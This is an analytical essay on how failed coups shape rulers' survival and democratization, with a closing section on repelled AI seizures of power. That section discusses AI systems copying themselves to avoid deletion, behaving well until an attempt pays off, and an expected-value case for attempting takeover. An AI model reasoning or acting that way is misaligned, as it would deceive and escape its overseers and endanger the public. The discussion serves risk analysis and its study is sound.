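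Sudduth and Bell built the model to test whether the way a dictator takes power predicts how he loses it. They argue that a ruler's support is normally hard to observe, because every dictator claims to be strong and people who dislike him have reason to hide it. Someone who has just overthrown an entire regime, by rebellion, mass protest or a coup that replaces the institutions as well as the leader, has shown everybody that his supporters will take risks for him. An heir or a general who ousts a colleague has given much less evidence of such support.

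In the model, leaders who overthrew a regime start with an advantage against one kind of threat, removal by a rival coalition through rebellion, protest or a regime-changing coup. In the first year in office, leaders who emerged from a reshuffle or a crisis appointment have about 13 times the odds of being removed this way as leaders who overthrew a regime. By the eighth year the ratio is about 2.6 and no longer statistically significant. Compared with leaders who took over by the normal rules, those who overthrew a regime keep their advantage for about nine years.

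Overthrowing a regime gives a ruler no clear protection against assassins, foreign armies or colleagues. This makes sense if the benefit comes from deterring people who would have to fight the ruler's supporters, because an assassin does not have to fight them and a colleague may be one of them.

A leader's risk of being overthrown also depends on the type of coup that brought them to power. Compared with leaders who did not take power in a coup, those who took power in a regime-changing coup had about 83% lower odds of falling to another regime-changing coup, while those who took power in a reshuffling coup had more than twice the odds of falling to another reshuffling coup. Sudduth and Bell conclude that the coup trap consists of successive reshuffling coups.

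The pattern could have other causes. Rebels who win a war often replace the old army with their own, so they may be safer because they control the soldiers, regardless of how much support others think they have. The advantage might also fade only because weak leaders in the other groups fall early, leaving stronger ones for comparison.

Sudduth and Bell did not study failed coups, but their argument has an implication for leaders who survive them. A ruler who defeats outsiders, such as junior officers who wanted a new regime, has publicly shown strength, which might deter other outsiders for some years. A ruler who defeats a plot by his own ministers has shown strength too, but also that his coalition was divided. He might then be safer from rebels and mass protest than from another plot by ministers.

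### Why guard units stay at home

The steps a ruler takes to prevent another coup can also change how he is likely to fall. In the 2017 article, Powell asks why authoritarian rulers often stay in power for decades while rebels control parts of their countries. Coup-proofing weakens the regular army, but it usually also creates a well-armed, well-trained force that could fight rebels. Much then depends on whether the ruler will let that force leave the capital.

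In 2014 Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, had a special operations force of about 10,000 under his direct control. The regular army was in far worse condition, and reports suggested that as many as 30,000 soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. That August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed elite troops throughout Baghdad to protect his position while other units were losing the north. He left office within weeks anyway, under political pressure from inside and outside Iraq, and Sudduth and Bell code his exit as a voluntary resignation.

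Saddam Hussein made the opposite choice in 1986, when Iran's army was about 100 kilometres from Baghdad. He expanded the Republican Guard, trained it properly and sent it to fight, while a new Special Republican Guard stayed behind to protect him from a coup. Powell thinks Saddam chose differently because he would have lost power if Iran had won. A young insurgency seldom threatens the capital, so a ruler who fears his own officers has little reason to send his bodyguards to fight it.

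If this is right, coup-proofing should encourage rebellion mainly where the ruler has reason to fear a coup. Powell tested this on 107 countries under authoritarian rule between 1971 and 2011. He measured coup-proofing with an index that rises with the number and size of the armed ground forces able to resist a coup, and ranges from 1 to 5.6 with a median of 1.6. For coup risk, he used the predicted chance of an attempt, based on income, growth, regime type, the size and budget of the army, the Cold War and the time since the last coup. The outcome was the start of a civil conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, excluding events that were in fact bloody coups.

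When coup risk is zero, the model finds no significant link between coup-proofing and civil conflict. For a heavily coup-proofed country, with a score of 3 on the index, the yearly chance of a conflict starting depends on how much the ruler has to fear:

| Predicted chance of a coup attempt | Yearly chance that a civil conflict starts | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1.5% | 7% |
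| 10% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 26% |

The last column assumes a constant yearly risk. A ruler who has just defeated a coup and built a new guard is likely to be near the bottom of the table, because a recent attempt usually raises the predicted risk of another.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Powell used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. Under the usual two-tailed test, the result is still significant in his basic model but narrowly misses the 5% level when he allows for lasting differences between countries. The model also includes economic growth only as part of coup risk, so a recession could be raising the risk of both a coup and a rebellion.

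The coefficients also imply that the pattern reverses below about 2.2 on the index, where more than half of the observations fall. In that range, a higher coup risk goes with fewer new civil conflicts. This may be because discontented groups inside a single, undivided army try a coup instead of a rebellion, but Powell does not discuss this.

Ethnic purges can have a similar effect. Powell cites the political scientist Philip Roessler, who found that expelling an ethnic group from government makes the group less likely to attempt a coup but more likely to start an insurgency. Recently expelled groups have money, contacts and experience that other groups lack. A ruler who responds to a failed coup by dismissing the plotters' whole ethnic group may therefore reduce the risk of another coup but raise the risk of an insurgency.

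Some rulers may knowingly accept a higher risk of civil war to reduce the risk of a coup. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, suggests from several African conflicts that some leaders are indifferent to an insurgency or even benefit from it. Powell (2012), in his dissertation *Coups and Conflict*, had argued that a leader who particularly fears a coup will probably tolerate an insurgency.

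### Does civil war bring survivors down?

Powell says his results do not mean these rulers are about to be overthrown, since a loyal guard can stop rebels from taking the capital. The exit figures partly support this, as rebels removed only 28 of the 773 leaders.

But a war can also bring a ruler down in other ways. In Sudduth and Bell's model, a continuing civil war multiplies the odds of removal by a rival coalition by about six. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth 2020) reports that coup attempts are about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, and that nearly one in four attempts since 1950 took place during one. Countries at war are often poor and badly governed, which would raise these figures even if the war itself did not weaken the ruler.

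Neglecting a rebellion can lead back to a coup, as happened in Mali. In early 2012 soldiers complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré was not giving them the resources to fight rebels in the north, which he denied. In March a mutiny at an army base turned into a coup that removed him, and Islamist groups then took nearly half the country.

Harsh repression of the public carries a different risk. *Tenure through Tyranny?* found that unusually mild repression is associated with coups, while repression far harsher than usual for the level of dissent is associated with removal by revolution. Purging officers is a separate policy from repressing the public, but a frightened ruler may do both.

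### When the failed coup becomes the war

In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin (2016) estimates that about a quarter of civil wars begin when a failed coup splits the state's security forces. She argues that this is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centres of power. A presidential guard with its own weapons and commander can be strong enough to stop the plotters from winning quickly but too weak to defeat them.

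Still, The Strategy Bridge reports her later finding that coup attempts are not particularly likely to bring about civil war. Both findings can be true because there have been so many coups. If there had been 100 civil wars since 1950, a quarter of them would be 25, or about one for every ten failed coups. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood*, finds that just under half of coup attempts cause at least one death.

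These wars also make it hard to classify some leaders as having survived a coup or lost to one. In June 1998 soldiers in Guinea-Bissau under General Ansumane Mané rose against President João Bernardo Vieira, who had dismissed Mané as army chief. Vieira held on with help from Senegalese and Guinean troops, but Mané's forces overthrew him eleven months later. A researcher could record Vieira as surviving a coup attempt and later falling to a rebellion, or could treat the whole conflict as a single successful coup.

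### Five survivors

Individual histories show how different the endings can be and how hard it is to trace them back to the failed coup.

| Leader | Failed attempts | How he left | Time since last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam | November 1960, February 1962 | Generals overthrew and killed him, November 1963 | 20 months |
| Haile Selassie, Ethiopia | December 1960 | Soldiers deposed him, September 1974 | nearly 14 years |
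| Hassan II, Morocco | July 1971, August 1972 | Died in office, July 1999 | nearly 27 years |
| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | 1975, 1980, 1993 | Rebels with NATO air support took his capital, August 2011 | nearly 18 years |
| Patrice Talon, Benin | December 2025 | Final term due to end, May 2026 | under six months |

Diem's fall is the most closely connected to earlier attempts. In 1960 paratroopers surrounded his palace, and he promised reforms to gain time until loyal troops arrived from outside Saigon, then abandoned the promises. In 1962 two air force pilots bombed the palace, which was closer to an assassination attempt than a coup. The generals who moved against him in 1963 had apparently learned from 1960. They first won over the commander of the troops around Saigon, whom Diem trusted, and took control of the division to the south that might have rescued him. They also knew that the United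 States, which paid for much of his army, would not defend him.

Haile Selassie's bodyguard tried to depose him in 1960 while he was visiting Brazil, and the army put the revolt down within days. The army itself removed him in 1974, after mutinies over pay and conditions, strikes, rising prices and a famine. Officers may have learned from the failed coup that the throne depended on them. But the 1974 crisis would have threatened most governments, and Ethiopia might have had a revolution even if the bodyguard had stayed loyal.

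Hassan II was in at least as much danger. In 1971 cadets stormed his birthday party and killed about a hundred people, and in 1972 air force jets fired on the plane bringing him home from France. His defence minister, General Mohamed Oufkir, died that night, officially by suicide. Hassan abolished the ministerial post and took control of the army himself. From 1975 he sent much of it to fight in Western Sahara, which kept potential plotters far from his palaces, whereas Maliki kept his best troops at home to guard against a coup. The deployment may have helped Hassan reign for so long, but he was also a king with a strong religious claim to rule, and Sudduth and Bell find that monarchs are much less likely than civilian dictators to fall to a rival coalition.

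Gaddafi fits the idea that coup-proofing replaces one threat with another. He spent decades building rival forces, and when eastern Libya rose in February 2011, parts of the regular army defected while brigades under his sons fought for him. Those brigades might well have won if NATO had not begun bombing in March. Sudduth and Bell accordingly code his exit as a foreign overthrow, but it is classified as a rebellion in the second coding in their appendix. The choice of coding would therefore change how Gaddafi counts in a study of whether coup survivors tend to fall to rebels.

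Loyal troops, with help from Nigerian jets, defeated the 7 December 2025 coup attempt against President Talon of Benin the same day. The constitution did not allow him a third term, and voters were due to choose his successor in April 2026. His finance minister, Romuald Wadagni, was the governing parties' candidate. Sudduth and Bell's rules would class an exit on that timetable as a voluntary resignation, but it would not show whether the failed coup had weakened Talon, because the date was fixed before the attempt.

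These five cases illustrate different endings and are not a representative sample. Two of the five leaders fell to soldiers, but that does not suggest that 40% of survivors do. Choosing Mikhail Gorbachev, Kenneth Kaunda and Corazon Aquino instead would make it look as though survivors usually leave through politics.

The cases that researchers choose to describe have a similar bias. None of the three rulers whom Timoneda and colleagues discuss at greatest length fell to a coup. Siaka Stevens retired in 1985, Houari Boumédiène died in office in 1978 and Mathieu Kérékou lost an election in 1991. But they serve as examples of rulers who gained a great deal of power after a failed attempt, and a ruler who fell to a second coup within months would not have had time to gain that power.

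## Does a defeated coup strengthen the regime, or only its leader?

Most dictatorships outlast a failed coup, but there is little evidence that the attempt strengthens them. The dictator usually gains power, often by taking it from the party, the army and the colleagues who will have to run the country after him. Political scientists have argued more about whether a failed coup makes a dictatorship more likely to become a democracy. One early study found that it roughly doubles the chance, but that result depends on a handful of countries, most of which were changing for other reasons.

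### How a leader can gain when his regime does not

On 1 August 1982, junior members of Kenya's air force seized the national broadcaster, the airport and the central bank and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. They were badly organised, many turned to looting, and loyal troops defeated them the same day.

According to Powell and colleagues, Moi next detained opposition leaders, took away parliament's right to obtain information from his office, and dismissed the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police. He then turned on Charles Njonjo, a minister who had run much of the internal security system and was strong enough to threaten him. Moi's allies hinted that Njonjo was a traitor, and within a year Njonjo had lost his cabinet post, party membership and seat in parliament. An early election in September 1983 removed many of his supporters. Civil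 servants also had to join the ruling party, KANU, whose officials could favour pro-Moi candidates for parliament.

Moi remained president for another twenty years after the failed coup of 1982. KANU, which had governed since independence in 1963, lost power in December 2002, at the first election after he had to step down. Several of its leading figures had left because Moi insisted on choosing an inexperienced successor. The party might have held together if it had had its own way of settling the succession. But KANU also lost votes because of corruption and a weak economy, and nobody can confidently trace its defeat to the events of 1982.

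Purges benefit a leader while he is in office, but they may harm the regime when he leaves. Researchers who follow leaders who survive a coup attempt only until they lose office will miss that harm.

A failed coup can also strengthen a regime without helping its leaders, as probably happened in Spain. In February 1981 civil guards stormed parliament while it was voting on a new prime minister. King Juan Carlos ordered the army to obey the constitution, and the coup collapsed by the next day. It discredited the officers who opposed Spain's new democracy, and there has been no open attempt since. But the governing party, which was already splitting, fell from 168 seats to 11 at the following year's election.

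### Do failed coups lead to democracy?

In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016), Thyne and Powell tested their idea that a failed coup can frighten a dictator into holding elections, using data on authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2008. A failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled a country's chance of becoming a democracy in a given year, and a successful coup had almost the same effect. They acknowledge that democracy is still unlikely in either case.

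Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues found in *Are coups good for democracy?* that the same regime stayed in place after 91% of failed coups against dictatorships. Only 6% led to democracy, and 3% led to a new dictatorship.

Those figures could mean that failed coups doubled the rate of democratization or had no effect, depending on how many dictatorships would have democratized anyway. Suppose the 6% covers three years. If an ordinary dictatorship has a 1% chance of becoming a democracy each year, about 3% would do so over three years, and failed coups would have doubled the rate. If the ordinary chance is 2% a year, about 6% would do so without any coup attempt. Similarly, the 91% shows that regimes usually survive a failed coup, but they usually survive three years without a coup attempt too.

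Derpanopoulos and colleagues also reran the earlier statistical tests. The apparent democratizing effect of coups disappeared once they controlled for whether the military was in power. Military governments have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to hand power back to civilians. Many dictatorships that have had coups were therefore likely to democratize anyway.

The effect also disappeared when Derpanopoulos and colleagues compared each dictatorship only with itself at other times. Michael Miller, who reanalysed their data, preferred to compare each country with itself, which allows comparisons between successive dictatorships. They replied that they had already reported results from that method in an appendix, and that each method has advantages and disadvantages.

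The choice between comparing years within a regime and within a country matters most for short-lived regimes. A junta might survive a coup attempt in its first year and hold free elections in its third. All of its years would then fall within three years of the attempt, leaving no quiet years for comparison, so it would add nothing to a test within regimes. A test within countries could compare it with a long, quiet dictatorship that came before. That uses more of the evidence, but it may attribute to the failed coup a difference that comes from the type of regime.

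### Thirteen transitions

Jonathan Powell later revisited his own finding with two other colleagues. They listed every transition to democracy that followed a failed coup in the original data and found only thirteen. The table adds how the previous ruler fell if he did not leave through the transition itself.

| Country and year of transition | Latest failed coup | What else removed a ruler around that time |
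|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1973 | October 1971 | Successful coup, March 1971 |
| Bolivia, 1982 | June 1981 | Successful coup, August 1981 |
| Ghana, 1979 | May 1979 | Successful coup, June 1979 |
| Haiti, 1990 | April 1989 | Successful coup, September 1988 |
| Mali, 1992 | July 1991 | Successful coup, March 1991 |
| Portugal, 1976 | November 1975 | Successful coup, April 1974 |
| Dominican Republic, 1962 | January 1962 | Assassination, 1961 |
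| Panama, 1989 | March 1988 | American invasion, December 1989 |
| Peru, 2001 | October 2000 | Removal by parliament, November 2000 |
| Philippines, 1987 | July 1986 | Mutiny and mass protests, February 1986 |
| Venezuela, 1958 | September 1958 | Mass protests, January 1958 |
| Madagascar, 1992 | July 1992 | None |
| Zambia, 1991 | June 1990 | None |

Six of the thirteen countries also had a recent successful coup, and in five others a ruler was forced out in another way. In the Dominican Republic, Mali, the Philippines, Portugal and Venezuela, the dictator had already left power before the failed coup. These cases can't support the idea that a dictator shaken by a failed coup reforms to save himself, because the plotters were attacking whoever had replaced him.

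That leaves Zambia and Madagascar. Madagascar's government had already scheduled elections when armed men took over a radio station and claimed power. Early reports called them soldiers, but later ones identified them as followers of a radical preacher. If the later reports are right, this was not a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, which requires plotters from inside the state.

The original result is fragile because it rests on only thirteen transitions. If failed coups do double the chance of democracy, about half of those transitions would have happened anyway, so the effect would amount to six or seven extra transitions in nearly sixty years.

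However, discounting the six transitions that also had a successful coup does not settle the matter, because many failed coups that no transition followed also came soon after a successful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 650 country-years followed a failed coup and 13 of them ended in democracy, or 2%. If 150 of the 650 also followed a successful coup, removing them and their six transitions leaves 7 in 500, or 1.4%. If 300 did, it leaves 7 in 350, which is still 2%. Powell and colleagues examined the transitions but not the failed coups without one, so they can't say which case is closer to the truth.

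Their list also depends on counting a country as democratic when it reaches +6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10. Another common measure would give 23 transitions instead of 13, including Nigeria in 1979 and Sierra Leone in 1996. They note that one of the extra cases, Ghana in 1969, also followed a successful coup, but they do not examine the other nine.

### When the transition comes first

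The late dating of transitions, mentioned earlier, is a more serious problem. In Mali, Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew the dictator Moussa Traoré in March 1991 and promised to hand power to civilians. That July his interior minister tried to seize power, and Touré said the plotters opposed the handover. An elected president took office in June 1992. The data show a failed coup followed by democracy within a year, although the transition was already under way before the coup attempt.

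Powell and colleagues point out that if General Gilbert Diendéré had held on to power in Burkina Faso in September 2015, scholars of democratization would have paid little attention to the transitional elections he cancelled.

This can make failed coups look helpful even if coups only ever prevent democracy. Suppose there are 100 dictatorships. In ten of them, the ruler has scheduled free elections that will go ahead unless a coup stops them. The other 90 will remain dictatorships. Plotters attempt coups in four of the ten and 16 of the 90, and half the attempts in each group succeed. Two of the planned elections are cancelled, so eight countries become democracies instead of ten. But two of the ten countries with a failed coup become democracies, or 20%, compared with six of the 80 that had no attempt, or 7.5%. Failed coups would therefore appear to more than double the chance of democracy.

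The obvious remedy is to record when each transition began, but rulers often announce reforms they do not intend to carry out. In September 1991 Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire appointed a long-standing opponent as prime minister, then sacked him a month later. Researchers who counted such appointments as the start of a transition would record many transitions that never happened.

### Zambia, step by step

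Powell and colleagues therefore examined the African cases one at a time, putting events in order to check whether the reforms had begun before the coup. Zambia best supports the original argument, because Kenneth Kaunda was still in power when he agreed to reforms.

Kaunda had run a one-party state for 17 years when protests over food prices broke out in June 1990. The protests had already led him to promise a referendum on one-party rule before the coup attempt on 30 June, so the attempt cannot explain why he began to liberalise. But afterwards he dropped the referendum and allowed a multiparty election, which he lost.

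The failed coup can explain at most why Kaunda moved from a referendum to an election, and perhaps why he did not rig the result. Powell and colleagues accept that this is some evidence of a change in policy, but nobody knows what he would have done without the coup attempt. Other rulers were making similar concessions at the time without facing a coup. Cape Verde's ruling party, for example, gave up its monopoly on power and lost an election in January 1991.

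Only one of the thirteen cases gives some support to the idea that a failed coup frightens a dictator into reform, and in that case mass protest had already pushed him toward it.

### Do failed coups push countries further along the same path?

Powell and colleagues suggest that failed coups reinforce the path a country was already on, because reformers and would-be dictators alike can use them to remove opponents. Burkina Faso is their best example of reformers benefiting. Protests and the loss of army support had forced out President Blaise Compaoré in October 2014, and an interim government was preparing elections. Diendéré, a Compaoré loyalist, led part of the presidential guard in a coup a month before the vote, partly because new rules barred Compaoré's allies from standing. He surrendered within a week. Parliament then disbanded the presidential guard, which had been the main threat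 to the elections, and voters chose a new president that November. The failed coup helped the transition but not the interim leaders, who were not candidates.

Moi's Kenya was already becoming more repressive before the 1982 coup attempt. He had made KANU the only legal party that June, two months earlier, and the plotters listed the loss of civil liberties among their reasons for acting. In Burundi, officers tried to overthrow President Pierre Nkurunziza in May 2015 as he sought a third term. He responded by purging Tutsi soldiers and attacking the independent press. Unlike KANU, Nkurunziza's ruling party kept power after he died in 2020, so a failed coup that strengthens a leader does not always weaken his regime.

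The argument is plausible, but the African cases give it only limited support. Powell and colleagues chose most of them because democracy followed a failed coup, and they were checking whether the coup had caused it. That is a fair way to test the earlier claim but a poor way to find out what failed coups usually do. They examine seven transitions and Kenya in detail, and Burundi and Turkey more briefly, while Africa alone has had more than 100 failed coups since independence.

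A country's path is also too easy to identify after the fact. Kaunda's Zambia was on a path to democracy if the story begins with the protests of June 1990, and on a path of one-party rule if it begins in the 1970s, so either outcome would have confirmed the theory. A proper test would fix the period in advance, for example by scoring each country's direction over the two years before a failed coup, without knowing what happened next. It would also compare these countries with similar ones that had no coup attempt, because governments often keep moving in the same direction anyway.

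Changes in repression don't help much in answering this question either. Derpanopoulos and colleagues found that in most dictatorships, state repression was slightly lower in the year after a failed coup than in the year before, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also compared killings by governments and their supporters in the twelve months before and after 30 failed coups between 1990 and 2014. The median change was zero, although killings rose in some countries. These results don't contradict Powell and colleagues, since gains by reformers in some countries could offset gains by dictators in others, but they do suggest that Turkey and Burundi were not typical.

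### Why protest might matter

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argue instead that what happens to a country after a coup attempt depends on whether the ruler also faces mass protest. A coup attempt shows that the ruling group is divided, which makes repression riskier because soldiers may refuse to fire on crowds. A ruler who faces both threats has more reason to offer reforms. Without protests, he can concentrate on the officers and ministers who might try again.

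The study examines yearly changes in Polity scores worldwide from 1950 to 2019. It defines mass protests as non-violent campaigns of more than 1,000 people that demanded a change of regime, and it assumes that the effects of a coup or a protest halve every two years. It uses exact dates so that a coup is not counted as the cause of a political change that happened earlier in the same year.

Democracy scores changed in 25% of the years during and soon after a coup attempt, compared with 6% of other years, and moves towards democracy were about as common as moves towards autocracy. Among countries that were not already democracies, a failed coup without protest had no clear effect in either direction. When a failed coup and mass protest came together, the predicted gain in democracy was about six points over four years on a 21-point scale, almost 80% larger than for protest alone.

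This fits Zambia and Kenya better than the idea that a failed coup alone frightens dictators into reform, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the measure of protest records only whether there was a campaign, not its size, and the largest protests are probably the most likely to split an army. A failed coup might then be a sign of strong protest and have no effect of its own. Second, precise dates don't solve the problem of transitions that began before the coup, because Polity scores change when institutions do. Madagascar's election came after the attack on the radio station, so it would still count as a change that followed a failed coup.

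The sample is also small, with 93 cases in which a coup attempt and mass protest came in the same year or a year apart, counting both failed and successful coups. When Dahl and Gleditsch left out one country at a time, the separate results for failed and successful coups were not consistently significant, though the combined result was more robust.

The lack of change in Polity scores after failed coups without protest is consistent with the evidence that survivors take more personal power. The Polity scale measures the rules for choosing and restraining a government, so the score may hardly change when a dictator replaces his generals with cronies in a country that already bans opposition parties.

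### What happens to democracies

None of these studies estimates how long democracies last after a failed coup compared with similar democracies that had none. The little evidence available mostly addresses other questions. Easton and Siverson found that elected leaders do not stay in office longer by purging after a failed coup, but this does not show whether elections continue.

Dahl and Gleditsch provide the closest evidence. When they added democracies to their sample, failed coups without mass protest still had no systematic effect on Polity scores, while successful ones were followed by clear falls. This is mildly reassuring, but the result averages democracies and dictatorships together.

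Freedom House (2016), an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, compared the scores of 20 countries before a coup or coup attempt between 2000 and 2013 with their scores three years after it. Eleven had significantly worse scores, four were unchanged and five had improved. But these figures include successful coups as well as failed ones, and overthrowing an elected government in itself lowers a country's score.

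The African transitions that Powell and colleagues examined give another rough indication. The table shows what became of each democracy.

| Democracy | Failed coup before or during the transition | Next successful coup |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 1979 | May 1979 | After two years |
| Zambia, 1991 | June 1990 | None so far |
| Mali, 1992 | July 1991 | After 20 years |
| Madagascar, 1992 | July 1992 | After 16 years |
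| Mali, 2013 | April 2012 | After seven years |
| Madagascar, 2013 | November 2010 | After nearly 12 years |
| Burkina Faso, 2015 | September 2015 | After six years |

Soldiers eventually overthrew six of the seven, so defeating one group of plotters did not protect these countries permanently. In Burkina Faso, disbanding the presidential guard removed one threat, but officers from the regular army took power in January 2022. The table cannot show whether the earlier failed coups made any difference. These were poor countries with long histories of coups, and they might have lost their democracies at the same rate if the failed coups had never happened.

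A better estimate is possible, though it would be imprecise. Nearly three-quarters of coup attempts occur in dictatorships, so about 60 of the roughly 245 failures on the Powell–Thyne list probably happened in democracies. Researchers could match each of those democracies with others of similar age and income and compare how many were still democratic five or ten years later. They would need to separate the two main ways democracies end, coups and takeovers by elected leaders, because a failed coup could affect them in opposite directions and the effects could cancel out in an overall average. It might reduce the risk of another coup by exposing disloyal officers, while making it easier for an elected leader to dismantle democracy.

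The follow-up would also need to be long. In February 1992 Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez tried and failed to overthrow Venezuela's elected president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, and other officers failed in a second attempt that November. Congress removed Pérez the following year over a corruption case, and voters chose his successor on schedule. Five years after the first attempt, Venezuela would have counted as a democracy that had survived. But Chávez, pardoned in 1994, won the presidency in a free election in December 1998. He held it until his death in 2013, and in that time he brought the courts and the electoral authorities under his control.

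## If a society repels one AI seizure of power, is the next one harder or easier?

Nobody has yet had to repel an AI seizure of power, so nobody knows. Some researchers expect a failed attempt to frighten people into building lasting defences. Others expect further attempts by stronger systems, and some think a capable enough system would succeed the first time. The coup record cannot settle this, but it shows which facts the answer depends on.

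### What people expect after a failed attempt

The hopeful view assumes that AI improves gradually. Weak systems are easier to stop than strong ones and worse at judging what they can get away with, so they are likely to misbehave first and get caught. Joe Carlsmith calls these early failures "warning shots" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He quotes Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Garfinkel hoped they would then stop building systems that "keep failing in this horrible, confusing way".

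Carlsmith agrees that a frightening failure could lead governments to recall products, pass laws, sign international agreements or ban some kinds of automated system. He points out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and that countries have avoided human cloning. An attempted seizure of power would presumably cause more alarm than a reactor accident.

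But he thinks it is "overoptimistic" to rely on this. People can recognise a problem without solving it, and a quick fix may only hide it. Penalising a model for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also make fewer obvious mistakes, which could look like an improvement in safety. Even if everybody understands the danger, some companies or governments may press ahead because they think the risk is small or the potential gain is large. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which kept getting worse for more than thirty years after scientists began to agree about it.

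In his view, failures could therefore keep happening and get worse until people deal with the causes. He lists the difficulty of building capable systems that won't seek power, the strong incentives to use capable systems anyway, and the number of people in a position to take the risk. These causes play the same role as the lasting conditions that make some countries prone to coups.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect no aftermath if the attacker is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book. In his review, Steven Adler says they fear a "one-strike-and-you're-out" problem.

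On this view, any attempt that people defeat must have come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID. Researchers still debate whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, but research that makes viruses more dangerous has continued with few restrictions.

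They do think people can learn from disasters when they understand the technology. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out the probable cause because they understood every component of the spacecraft. AI developers train their systems rather than designing them part by part, so they usually can't find the equivalent fault and instead retrain the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

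The claim about superintelligence doesn't specify how many weaker systems might try to seize power first. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system, and whether a hostile one would defeat humanity. All three views could therefore be right about different periods. A society might learn from its first few scares, then face stronger attackers, and finally lose to a system that made no mistakes.

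The coup data cannot test whether a superintelligence would win at the first attempt. States survive even successful coups, so someone is always left to record them. If an AI system took permanent control, there might be no independent researchers left to record it, and any society still able to study the question would have repelled every attempt it faced.

### Why halving the success rate may not be enough

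As with coups, the risk depends on both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Suppose a society expects one AI seizure attempt in the next ten years, with a 20% chance of success. It then repels an attempt and builds defences that halve the success rate to 10%, but three more attempts follow in the ten years after that. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27%.

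The defences make each attempt less likely to succeed, but the society is still in more danger than before. With two attempts, the total risk would be 19%, slightly lower than the original 20%. With three, the defences would have to cut the success rate of each attempt to about 7% to keep the total risk at 20%.

The number of attempts could rise for reasons unrelated to the first. Carlsmith expects more and more developers to become able to build highly capable systems unless someone acts to prevent it. A ban on such systems would reduce the number of possible attackers.

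The next table shows what happens if the success rate changes after the first repelled attempt. The figures are invented.

| Chance that each new attempt succeeds | At least one success in three attempts | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 27% | 65% |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 17% | 19% |
| 10%, then two percentage points more each time | 32% | 88% |

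Garfinkel's hope resembles the second row, where people learn something from every failure and the total risk never goes above 19%, however many attempts there are. Carlsmith's worry is closer to the third row. All three rows start with the same improvement, so the size of the first response matters less than whether defences keep improving afterwards.

These calculations also assume that people know how good their defences are. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the defences stop every attempt and an even chance that they do nothing, leaving each attempt with a 20% chance of success. After three repelled attempts, there would still be a 34% chance that the defences did nothing, because a society with useless defences would survive three attempts about half the time. Repelling a few attempts is therefore weak evidence that a society is safe.

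### Can people find and remove the attacker?

A failed coup helps a ruler partly because it exposes the plotters, so he can arrest them. Plotters who stay free, as Colonel Honasan did in the Philippines, may try again.

An AI developer would have one advantage over a ruler in investigating a failed attempt to seize power. It can keep detailed records of what the system did and rerun it many times under similar conditions, while a ruler has only witnesses and confessions. If the attempt took place on the developer's own computers, people might learn more about it than any dictator has learned about a coup.

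But an AI system may be harder to remove than an officer. Carlsmith points out that a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers could be very difficult to eradicate. In an extreme case, people might have to shut down the internet or destroy existing computers to be sure of getting rid of it. Deleting 99 out of 100 copies would achieve much less than arresting 99 out of 100 plotters, because the last copy could make more.

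Deleting every copy of the system would leave in place the training methods that produced it. A ruler who purges his officers can choose replacements he trusts, but a developer that trains a replacement in the same way has little reason to expect better behaviour. Other developers' systems may have the same fault. The evidence on purges therefore applies to AI only when people can contain the system and correct whatever made it seek power.

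### Would other systems be deterred?

Deterrence works on officers because an officer who stays loyal normally keeps his job, his income and his life. An AI system, by contrast, might expect its developer to retrain or replace it within months even if it behaves perfectly.

Suppose winning is worth 10 to an AI system, while a failed attempt and ordinary replacement are both worth 0. Any chance of success would then make an attempt worthwhile, and harsher treatment after a failure would change nothing if deletion is already the worst outcome. If the system instead expected cooperation to achieve some of its aims, and valued that at 4, it would need a better than 40% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile.

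Carlsmith suggests that a system might receive more reward for cooperating than for seeking power. Siaka Stevens similarly paid his loyal soldiers. But this reasoning applies only to systems that compare these prospects. A developer that trained a system not to want power would not need to deter it.

A quiet period after a repelled attempt would also be hard to interpret. According to Carlsmith, a capable system with long-term aims might behave well for a long time because an open attempt was not yet worth the risk. The generals who overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem had apparently learned from an earlier failed coup. Later AI systems could also learn from a failed attempt, since developers train them on large amounts of public text.

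About half of coup attempts fail, partly because plotters misjudge their chances. If AI systems judged theirs better and waited for good odds, they would make fewer attempts, but a larger share would succeed. Carlsmith thinks the period of obvious failures might be very short, because a system clever enough to see why power is useful may soon be clever enough to see when it would be caught.

### Do attackers get stronger between attempts?

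AI systems are likely to be much more capable a year after a failed attempt to seize power, unless people stop developing them. This is probably the biggest difference between AI and coups. An army is not usually twice as capable a year after a failed coup. If anything, as Sudduth argues, its officers are less able to organise for a while.

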